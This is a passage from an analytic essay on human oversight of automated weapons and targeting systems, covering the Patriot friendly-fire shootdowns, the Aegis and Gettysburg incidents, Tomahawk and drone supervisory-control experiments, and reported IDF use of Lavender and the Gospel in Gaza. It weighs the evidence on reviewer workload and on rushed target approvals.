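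Even without extra equipment, crews had a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days against nine ballistic missiles, and thought that Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were five million such observations and the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million. It would raise five false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so five out of 14 alarms would be false even though the computer was almost never wrong about any single aircraft. The record for anti-radiation missiles was worse. The 11 engagements involved nine ballistic missiles and two aircraft, so the only "anti-radiation missile" that a Patriot battery fired at was the Tornado.

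Reasoning like this within a minute is hard for a crew, especially after a long quiet watch. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to establish vigilance at the proper time, and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Engagements were indeed rare in the war. Sixty batteries on duty for 30 days make 1,800 battery-days. If a single battery handled each of the 11 engagements, a battery could expect to fire about once in 164 days. The average reviewer load was therefore close to zero, and adding reviewers would not have helped a crew that had only a minute to decide.

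Hawley gives several reasons why people do this job badly. Watching for something that almost never happens is mentally tiring, and attention fades. A long run of correct classifications makes checking seem pointless. People who rarely control the system themselves also lose their feel for it, so they notice an abnormal situation late and then have to work out what is happening before they can judge whether to step in. Patriot crews had to do all of this before time ran out, and quiet watches gave them no chance to practise it.

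*Machine Failing* recounts that the Army started its Patriot Vigilance Project to examine the alertness and discipline of operators. The inquiry widened to cover 20 years of the system's development and ended with a warning against putting too much blame on the operators.

There had been earlier warnings. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war, where a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war confident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on the automatic mode, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Testing had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to the writer Paul Scharre, quoted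 in *Machine Failing*, the Army neither corrected the fault nor told trainees about it.

### Changes to procedures, confirmation and training

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The restriction shows that wrongful launches are easy to eliminate if one accepts the risk of missing a real attack. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions still applied.

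Other proposals were meant to give crews better evidence. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, improve the links between air-defence systems, and give returning aircraft safe corridors. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever the transponder failed. These last two measures look especially good because they take up none of the minute the Patriot crew has to decide. A pilot who learns of the fault an hour earlier can follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

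Outside confirmation helps only if the source can avoid the battery's error. In the F/A-18 case, a second Patriot radar nearby did not. A different kind of sensor, or a control centre that knows where its own aircraft are, would be more likely to reveal a false track.

The Army also changed its training, which now covers incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. But by Hawley's account in 2017, training was not substantially longer, soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient, and similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He wants training built around difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

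*Machine Failing* suggests that even experienced crews would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information. This seems right for the F/A-18, although a better-trained director might have remembered the mode. It is less clear for the Tornado, because a crew who knew that descending aircraft could trigger the missile symbol might have used part of their minute to watch the flight path. That would probably have been enough, although they would have risked their lives by relying on it.

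### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy has a comparable system in Aegis, the one aboard Vincennes. CSET compares the functions that each system offers:

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies the track | Three settings, usable separately or together: query IFF within an area, assign an identity, remove false tracks from the display | Automatic identification mode |
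| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

The main difference, according to CSET, is that the Army leaned towards the machine's decision when using these functions, while the Navy leaned towards the person's. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system could do it automatically, and a Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. Hawley adds a technical complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

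Selectable modes let a ship's crew match the degree of automation to the threat. The crew might let the computer clear weather clutter off the screen but keep the decision to fire. But a preference for human judgement does not guarantee good judgement, as CSET acknowledges with the example of Vincennes. The two services also have different missions and only a handful of accidents between them, so there is too little evidence to say which approach is safer.

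A more recent accident adds to the doubt. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports that on the night of 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. One missile hit its target, whose aircrew ejected and were rescued. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

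The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just taken over and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. The investigation also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025) and that his team could not help him regain it. It called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*) and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, points to a lack of integrated training.

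A person made this decision, on a ship whose service favours human decisions, and the result closely resembled the Tornado shootdown. In both cases, people took a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat without knowing that the equipment was broken. A warning that IFF was unreliable, shown beside each track, might have helped the Gettysburg's new watch more than another sailor would have.

### Limits that a commander sets in advance

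Requiring a person to approve every shot can also be dangerous. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who handle each one may be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through. Hawley supports a high degree of automation for such attacks, and the Defense Science Board accepted that Patriot's largely automatic protocol would suit them. Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* for slowing some decisions down, but also accepts machine speed in missile defence. (Talbert thinks the Patriot crews could see the alternatives but gave them too little weight, whereas newer software may never show them.) Failing to stop a missile can be far deadlier than either shootdown. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

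If nobody can respond in time, the human decision has to come earlier. A commander can decide beforehand what the system may fire at automatically, in which area and for how long, and leave everything outside those limits to a person. Suppose a commander in Kuwait had allowed automatic fire only at tracks that were faster than any aircraft and came from likely launch areas in Iraq. The system would not have fired automatically at a descending Tornado. Anti-radiation missiles are harder to separate from aircraft by speed, so the commander might have required a person's approval and a report from outside the battery before firing at them. The commander can take hours over such choices, consult the people who plan the air routes and test the limits against recorded flights, which a crew with one minute cannot do.

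The Patriot system's classification criteria were already limits, in effect, in 2003, but engineers had written them for missiles found anywhere in the world, and nobody had adapted them to Iraq. The British board wanted much tighter criteria based on the known Iraqi threat. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the allies soon controlled the air, and batteries that might have faced many incoming missiles instead had large numbers of friendly aircraft overhead. Limits that made sense on the first day needed revision within days, which requires somebody with the authority to change them and an expiry date.

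Limits can also fail in a way that tighter numbers will not fix. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the batteries were sensibly set to use automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, but the false track looked like a ballistic missile and met that condition. Catching a false radar report would require checking it against an independent sensor, and some real missiles would arrive before the second sensor detected them.

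How finely a commander can set the limits depends on choices made long before a war. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends certification to reveal design choices before the government awards a contract. The argument is a little too strong, since the Army and Air Force changed their firing procedures within days in 2003. But those changes could only hold back the launchers, which led to the order that may have killed White, or move the authority to fire, which left the batteries unable to respond to a fast attack. Neither change gave the crews a better way to tell a missile from an aircraft.

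## Tomahawk retargeting experiments: how much one person can supervise

The Patriot crews of 2003 usually had nothing to decide, then had to make one decision within a minute. At about the same time, the US Navy was preparing for the opposite problem, in which one person would supervise many weapons at once. Its Tomahawk cruise missile had been "fire-and-forget", but an upgrade, the Tactical Tomahawk, would let commanders redirect missiles in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that this required an entire system of human control where none had existed. Designers therefore couldn't study people already doing the job, as they normally would.

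Mary Cummings, an engineer who later worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Stephanie Guerlain therefore simulated the job. They published their estimates in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007).

### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, and an urgent target appeared every two or four minutes. Each of the six combinations had 13 or 14 participants. The researchers measured overall performance, the share of time that participants were busy, and situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that, at both arrival rates, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles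 than with 8 or 12, and participants supervising 16 had no spare time.

The limit stayed somewhere above 12 missiles even when urgent targets came twice as often, but an experiment with only three missile counts could easily miss a drop from, say, 15 to 13. Cummings and colleagues point out that studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The close match is probably partly luck, since they say the saturation point depends on the task, the degree of automation, the tempo, training and experience.

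Jones and Guerlain (2004) tried to confirm the result in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*. They had 42 University of Virginia students supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without a matrix to help them choose which missile to redirect. The matrix was useful, but the results "failed to verify previous missile loading estimates". The sample may have been too small to show the drop, or the limit may vary with the interface and the people. Either way, this evidence is too weak to justify a 12-missile limit in a navy manual.

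### Estimating capacity from attention and waiting

A more general approach starts from how long each vehicle can manage alone. Researchers working on ground robots had proposed a formula for the number that one person can control, which they called fan-out:

capacity = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Suppose each drone can fly alone for ten minutes before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes the operator can look after five other drones for two minutes each, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. The operator's capacity is therefore 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones. With six drones, the operator is busy for the whole twelve-minute cycle, which is a load of exactly 1 in the terms used for target reviewers.

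Drones don't take turns so neatly. If two need help at once, the second has to wait, and because the schedule has no gaps, the delay passes on to the others. The operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added both kinds of waiting:

capacity = time left alone ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

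If a drone waits half a minute on average because the operator is busy with another one, capacity falls to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5. If the operator also takes two and a half minutes to notice the problem, capacity falls to 10/5 + 1 = 3, half the original figure. In this example, an alarm that made the operator notice at once would bring capacity back to 5. Removing the wait but not the delay in noticing would bring it only to 3.2.

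The formula is rough. It counts a minute that a drone spends waiting as a minute of the operator's attention, although the operator may be spending that minute on another drone whose needs the formula already includes. The waiting time is best understood as a penalty for letting drones fly badly. It also changes with the number of drones, so a figure measured with four drones can't be reliably applied to ten. Cummings and Mitchell claim only to set an upper limit, not to predict how many vehicles a person can handle.

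They also mention a simpler rule, which is to keep operators busy no more than 70% of the time. Several studies, including the Tomahawk one, found that performance suffers badly above that level. In the example above, four drones would keep the operator busy 67% of the time and five would take 83%, so the rule would allow four.

### Four drones and four kinds of help

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones sent to destroy time-sensitive targets during an attack on enemy air defences. They were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. After up to two hours of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each person had one of four versions of the software, so there were only three people per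 version:

| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed target times, arrival times and the next expected action in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also marked periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

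Problems that people hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The average wait was 264 seconds for unnoticed problems and 35 seconds for queues, while dealing with a drone took 82 seconds. In the harder session, including these waits cut estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version.

The superactive version, which acted unless the operator vetoed it, had the smallest cut, 36%. People still missed events that the computer could not handle, such as a drone flying into a threat area. The estimate of higher capacity also doesn't account for strikes that the operator never looked at, because it is based on delays, and a strike that goes ahead without a veto causes none.

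The active version did worst, which the researchers had not expected. Its recommendations solved one schedule clash at a time and sometimes created another. Participants could ignore the recommendations or change the plan another way, but they kept adjusting the schedule to follow them and lost track of the drones. Long queues then formed late in the harder session, when several difficult changes of plan came at once. Participants using this version were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

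Unlike people who rubber-stamp recommendations, these operators gave the advice too much attention. A recommendation can overload a person even while they are working hard on it. With three people per version, one or two unusual participants could produce this pattern, and the differences in unnoticed waiting between versions were not statistically significant in the overall comparison. More replanning had a much clearer effect, leading to longer queues and more unnoticed problems.

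The software recorded a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing visible. It could not distinguish daydreaming from silent thought, so some of those 264 seconds may have been deliberation. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit an hours-long strike into 30 minutes, so the measured times cannot safely be applied to a real operation.

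### Matching missiles to missions

Before anyone supervises missiles in flight, planners must match missiles to missions. Cummings and colleagues compared two displays for this task. One gave planners detailed data on missile capabilities and mission requirements, with only light filtering by the computer. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow down the possible matches.

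In preliminary results, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but they also felt that the graphical one did not give enough detail to understand the problem fully. The second complaint is serious because the planner needs that detail to find out whether the algorithm has left out a good match after someone entered a wrong range or an outdated constraint. The graphical display saves reading time partly by omitting information the planner needs to check the algorithm's matches.

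Later work found no version that avoided the dilemma. In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three ways of dividing a mission-planning task between person and computer, and none was clearly best across their measures. They conclude that the choice depends on what the user wants most, such as a lower workload or better mission performance. This seems to favour the detailed display for a force with plenty of planners and a day to plan, but a planner with ten minutes left may have to accept a search that nobody can fully follow.

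*Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization* describes TRACS, a tool that reconstructs the steps a person took while working with an automated planner. The tool's developers have applied it to military strikes. A record of these steps could help distinguish someone who compared several matches from someone who accepted the first, which a good final match alone does not show. The record would show only what the person did with the interface, which is not always the same as what they considered.

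### Keeping reviewers below saturation

These experiments support measuring how busy target reviewers are and acting before they run out of time. The four reviewers in the earlier example could finish at most 48 nominations an hour. If the 70% rule holds for them too, they should get no more than 33 an hour. The force would need eight reviewers to handle all 60 nominations that arrive each hour without exceeding 70% of their capacity. Nobody has established that 70% is the right figure for reviewing targets, but the reason for leaving slack applies to any work that arrives in bursts.

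Workload is relatively easy to measure when every task passes through software. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how representing an operator's work as separate tasks lets designers track workload and the flow of tasks among team members. Cummings and colleagues found that readings from body sensors were noisy and varied widely from person to person, and they judged the technology of the time unfit for operational use. *Dynamic Operator Overload* presents a model that uses eye fixations and time constraints to predict, in real time, when a drone operator is about to miss something. Alerts based on the model halved the damage to drones compared with no alerts.

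A cap works only if it limits how many nominations the software sends to reviewers. If the software sends 60 an hour and the force tells reviewers to do only 33, the other 27 pile up, and the pressure to approve them quickly grows. Nominations that never reach a reviewer must remain unapproved. A commander can reduce the harm from missed targets by giving urgent nominations priority.

Moving work to someone else is better than dropping it, provided that person has time. The active version of the drone software in effect tested this idea. It predicted busy periods and suggested spreading the work out, but left that to the operator, who was already the busiest part of the system. A supervisor or a fixed rule should probably move the work instead. The work also has to be moved early. In the simulation, a request to postpone a strike was almost certain to succeed 15 minutes ahead and certain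 to fail at the last moment. A new reviewer also needs time to understand a case, so it makes sense to move nominations that nobody has opened yet.

Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness also declines when people are bored, as on a quiet Patriot watch. Adding reviewers until each has almost nothing to do would replace inattention from overload with inattention from boredom.

### Routing alerts by the operator's load

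Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose automatically adjusting the flow of work on submarines. They consider a sailor who helps run the combat system and also watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Software investigates suspicious events and writes out its reasoning for the sailor to review. Alerts about serious intrusions are mixed with alerts about outdated printer software and faults that nobody can repair at sea, so sailors learn to ignore the alerts.

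The usual remedy is to send a person only the cases that the software rates as risky or uncertain. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats the reviewer's capacity as constant. They would estimate the crew's load from data that the submarine already records. For example, the load counts as high if there is a torpedo in the water, or if the boat is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. They would separately estimate exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are active.

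The system would then choose one of four actions for each alert: handle it automatically and log it, show the sailor the single riskiest step in the reasoning, ask for a review of the whole chain, or send it to specialists ashore if communications allow. It would keep low-value alerts away from the sailor when load is high, and lower the threshold for bringing alerts to someone's attention when exposure is high.

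Conklin and colleagues present a design and report no experiment. They call their central claim, that such data can predict when human review gets worse, a hypothesis. The thresholds still need calibration against recorded data and actual review performance. The authors also recognize that handling more alerts automatically could train sailors to approve whatever is left, so they require an audit log of every hidden case and regular samples that a person must review. Their proposal to use the volume of alerts as one of the inputs creates a further weakness. An attacker who can set off many false alerts could make the crew look overloaded, and the system might then hide more of the low-ranked alerts.

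Allowing for the reviewer's condition is sound, but the automatic action needs care if anyone applies it to targets. A hidden cyber alert leaves an event unexamined, whereas a nomination handled automatically might become a strike that nobody reviewed. Load-based routing could reasonably delay or withhold nominations, or send difficult ones to a less busy team, but it should not reduce the checking that a strike requires.

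### From steering missiles to judging civilian harm

Participants in the drone experiment faced an easier kind of decision than target reviewers do. The targets came with the mission plan, already labelled as high, medium or low priority, and the software allowed a drone to fire only when the simulated rules of engagement were met. Participants were formally responsible for judging whether to arm and fire, but most of their work was keeping drones on schedule and away from threats. A target reviewer has to judge whether an expected number of civilian deaths is excessive, which is harder to score than whether a drone arrived late because two careful lawyers may disagree about the answer.

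That makes it hard to know how many nominations one person can review. More experienced operators might manage more missiles than the participants, while a reviewer who has to study a building and the people in it might manage far fewer nominations. Mistakes can also stay hidden. If an overloaded reviewer approves a strike on a family home, the force may record a successful strike and never learn who was inside, so its performance figures could still look good long after the checking had become worthless.

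A military could get part of the answer by adding test nominations with known errors, such as a wrong building or an outdated photograph, to exercises and increasing the workload until reviewers stop catching them. This would work best for misidentified targets. Proportionality judgements often have no agreed answer to score against, but reviewers could judge the same case twice, once with plenty of time and once with a full queue. If they approve more civilian deaths when they are busy, the workload is influencing a judgement that should depend on the facts of the attack.

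## Gaza from 2023: reviewing targets nominated by Lavender and the Gospel

Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. In the war that followed, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help find people and buildings to bomb in Gaza. Intelligence officers later told journalists that reviewers had approved some of these targets within seconds. Unlike the crews of Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, these reviewers did not have to decide before an attacker reached them, so their lack of time needs another explanation.

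The IDF disputes much of what the officers described. Most of the evidence is anonymous testimony from the officers and official statements from the IDF.

### What the two systems reportedly do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that investigate together, described it in November 2023 after interviewing seven current and former intelligence officials, according to Common Dreams. The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief, who said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was talking about the May 2021 operation and counting targets produced, not strikes. For the later war, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported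 more than 22,000 targets struck by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day. The IDF said AI helped it select many of them.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the same two outlets, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the Lavender system marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men so that the air force could bomb them once they had entered their family homes.

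*„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with Woodcock and Rehak about their research, describes Lavender as scoring everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to, or be close to, a militant group. The software learns patterns of behaviour from known members and looks for people who behave similarly. Someone then sets a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.

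The threshold determines both the length of the list and its quality. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80, of whom 5% are civilians, and another 10,000 score between 60 and 80, of whom 25% are civilians. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 doubles the list and triples the share of civilians, from 5% to 15%. A commander who asks for more targets may get them this way without anyone gathering new evidence.

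Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It could not see exactly what went into Lavender, but it examined Israeli military publications describing methods that treat shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address as grounds for suspicion. People who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses often, so such methods can wrongly flag them.

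### The claims and the IDF's replies

The IDF responded to the Lavender report in April 2024 with a statement that The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints in full. It had to respond again after Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA* (a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage) in September 2026, a documentary in which 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers describe their work. A military source explained the approval process in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. Some weeks after the premiere, the IDF published a ten-page response, which Fabian summarises in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*.

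| Claim | Who made it | What the IDF has said |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks | Abraham's intelligence sources | It is a database that cross-references intelligence, and a person's inclusion does not make them a target |
| About 10% of its identifications were wrong | The same sources, who described an internal check | The IDF uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one |
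| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One of the six officers | Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions |
| The rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative | Two of the six officers | No directive ever gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number |
| Commanders approved risking 500 civilians for one target | One participant in *NAZA* | The IDF never planned, approved or carried out any such strike |

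The officer's account of the 20-second review and the IDF's response could both be true, because he described what he did and the IDF described what its directives require. His account is also consistent with the IDF's claim that AI never independently selected a target, since a person still approves the nomination in a 20-second review.

They contradict each other about what Lavender is, because a score for likely membership is a prediction and the IDF denies using AI to make such predictions. They also disagree about the casualty numbers, although less than it first appears. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the IDF acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

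The New York Times, which drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, traced a change in these thresholds to an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives, even against junior fighters. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), mainly about later strikes on Iran, adds from the same investigation that the IDF at first had a limit of 500 civilian lives a day but dropped it within days. A threshold that formally sets only the approver's rank could in practice work as permission to kill 20 people if the officer who receives the request has many others to approve and rarely refuses.

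The IDF's other main defence is that its critics saw only the beginning of the process. The source quoted by JNS described five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and a reassessment if new information arrives. A military official told i24NEWS (2026) that there were seven stages and that everyone interviewed in the film had worked in the first. The two sources may have divided the same process differently. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

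If the IDF is right, a 20-second check by an intelligence officer was not the only check before a strike. But later stages catch a mistaken identity only if someone rechecks the identification against independent evidence. A legal adviser who reads the same file will probably accept the name in it and concentrate on the building and the bomb. Similarly, the second Patriot battery in 2003 seemed to confirm the missile track but provided no independent evidence.

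No outside party has verified the 20 seconds, the 10%, the 37,000 or the IDF's account of its own reviews. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. The length of the list is also uncertain. According to UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel*, one participant in *NAZA* spoke of up to 70,000 flagged phone numbers. That would fit 37,000 people if most of them had two phones.

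The film adds witnesses but doesn't independently confirm the Lavender report, because Abraham is behind both and some of the sources may overlap. In The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, the IDF objects that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served. Their anonymity is understandable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* (2026) reports that the IDF's chief of staff promised to examine legal action against those involved, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he would seek to revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames soldiers. Time-stamped records of each review would show whether the reviews took 20 seconds, and no witness would have to be named.

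### What fits into 20 seconds

The officer who gave this figure said he used the time only to check that the person Lavender had marked was a man. This check presumably works because the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman's name or voice suggests that the software has picked the wrong person or that someone else now has the phone.

Checking that the target is male catches some errors, but it is a weak check because a civilian man always passes. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and half of those are women, the reviewer removes 50 and leaves 50 errors among 950 targets, or about 5%. If only one in ten of the wrong nominations is a woman, 90 errors remain among 990 targets, or about 9%.

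The other questions take longer:

- **Does he belong to the armed group?** The reviewer would have to read the intelligence behind the score and look for an innocent explanation. Abraham's sources said the army did not require this.
- **Is this still his phone?** He may have sold it or lent it to a cousin. Finding out could mean comparing recent calls and locations with older ones.
- **Is he at home now?** One soldier in *NAZA* described the bombing of an apartment after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. His two young daughters were at home, and both died.
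- **Who else is in the building?** Somebody has to count the residents and any displaced relatives staying with them, shortly before the strike.
- **Could another weapon, direction or hour spare them?** This is work for planners, who need the answers to the earlier questions first.

A former Israeli officer gives a similar list in JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike*. He took part in dozens of discussions about expected civilian harm and served during the Gaza operations of 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, but had not watched the film. Some of the IDF's critics remember the older practice similarly. In testimony to The Guardian, relayed in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, sources say that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what changed after 7 October.

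### How approval becomes a formality

The same sources said that superiors constantly pressed them for more targets and shouted at them. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) quotes another intelligence source, who said that staff were judged by how many targets they produced and had no time to look into any of them deeply. The pressure may have started with Netanyahu. The Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, citing +972, reports in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* that he was told two days into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and asked why it wasn't 5,000. TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel, so this account needs confirmation from another source.

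A reviewer under this pressure could still send doubtful cases back, but the accepted error rate made that harder to justify. Ynet, citing The Guardian, reports that the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate, after which the IDF approved extensive use of the system. The IDF had accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong, so a general worry about errors was no longer a reason to stop a particular strike. The reviewer needed a reason specific to that strike and was unlikely to find one in 20 seconds.

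The error rate estimated from the sample is also uncertain. If the unit checked 200 names and found 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,500 of the 37,000 people wrongly marked. The estimate would no longer apply if someone later lowered the threshold. And if the checkers relied on the same phone data as the software, they may have missed some of its errors.

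Amoroso and colleagues describe incentives that also encourage officers to accept the software's recommendations. An officer who wrongly overrules the software will take the blame personally, but one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. The nominated target is already on the screen, while the reasons against it take effort to find. One of the officers quoted by Arab News said that after losing people on 7 October it was easier to let the machine decide, because it "did it coldly".

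Measuring reviewer load would not reveal any of this. Cutting a review from 30 minutes to 20 seconds reduces the load by a factor of 90, so the queue disappears and the unit looks well staffed. Automation bias doesn't fully explain the problem either. By Abraham's account, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, so even a sceptical reviewer with plenty of time could follow the rules and approve a target after confirming only that the target was male. Giving that reviewer more time would help only if the rules also required them to check more.

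Mistakes were unlikely to show up later. TRT Haber, relaying +972, says the records listed as a terrorist anyone who was killed after the software had marked them. It also says the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026. The IDF says its assessments after strikes led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Even hundreds would be a small share of the 22,000 targets struck by December 2023 alone.

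### Precautions in attack and a self-imposed tempo

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to verify targets and take precautions only as far as is feasible. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the IDF says its strikes follow the rules on precautions. The law sets no minimum time for a review. A soldier under fire may lawfully check less than a planner with a week to prepare, so whether a short review in Gaza was lawful depends largely on how much checking the reviewer's circumstances allowed.

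Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. A government warned of a nuclear attack faces inherent scarcity, because the missiles arrive in under 30 minutes. They argue that in the reported Gaza practice, commanders induced the scarcity by making people keep pace with the software, and that the resulting checks did not satisfy the duty of precaution. They also argue that by accepting a 10% error rate, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking unlawful targets. This argument seems weaker to me than the first, since any large campaign is virtually certain to include some mistakes, and the 10% refers to names marked rather than people attacked. But knowing the error rate makes it harder to defend a check that leaves most of the errors in place.

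Dorsey and Bo use the IDF's reported practice to question the assumption that decision-support systems are harmless because a person makes the decision. They argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight until people have little meaningful part in decisions the law treats as theirs. Dorsey notes separately that militaries tend to treat the software's errors as not critical because they expect a person to correct them. If the reviewer relies on the software, nobody corrects those errors.

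Amy Neustein takes the opposing view that Israel did not choose the pace. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises her opinion article in Israel National News. Hamas held more than 240 hostages, other enemies threatened Israel on several fronts, and the United States and European governments were pressing it to finish the intense phase quickly. American forces in Afghanistan, by contrast, had almost two decades to study their targets. Neustein thinks that insisting on human checks alone might have pushed the IDF towards cruder methods of attack.

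These are serious reasons for urgency, and they limited what was feasible, because analysts and days were both short. But they apply much more to some targets than to others. An hour's delay in striking a rocket crew that is about to fire may get people killed, but a junior member asleep at home will usually still be there an hour later. According to Abraham's sources, the army waited for such men to go home at night. It could have used that time to check who they were, and left only the count of people in the building for the last minutes.

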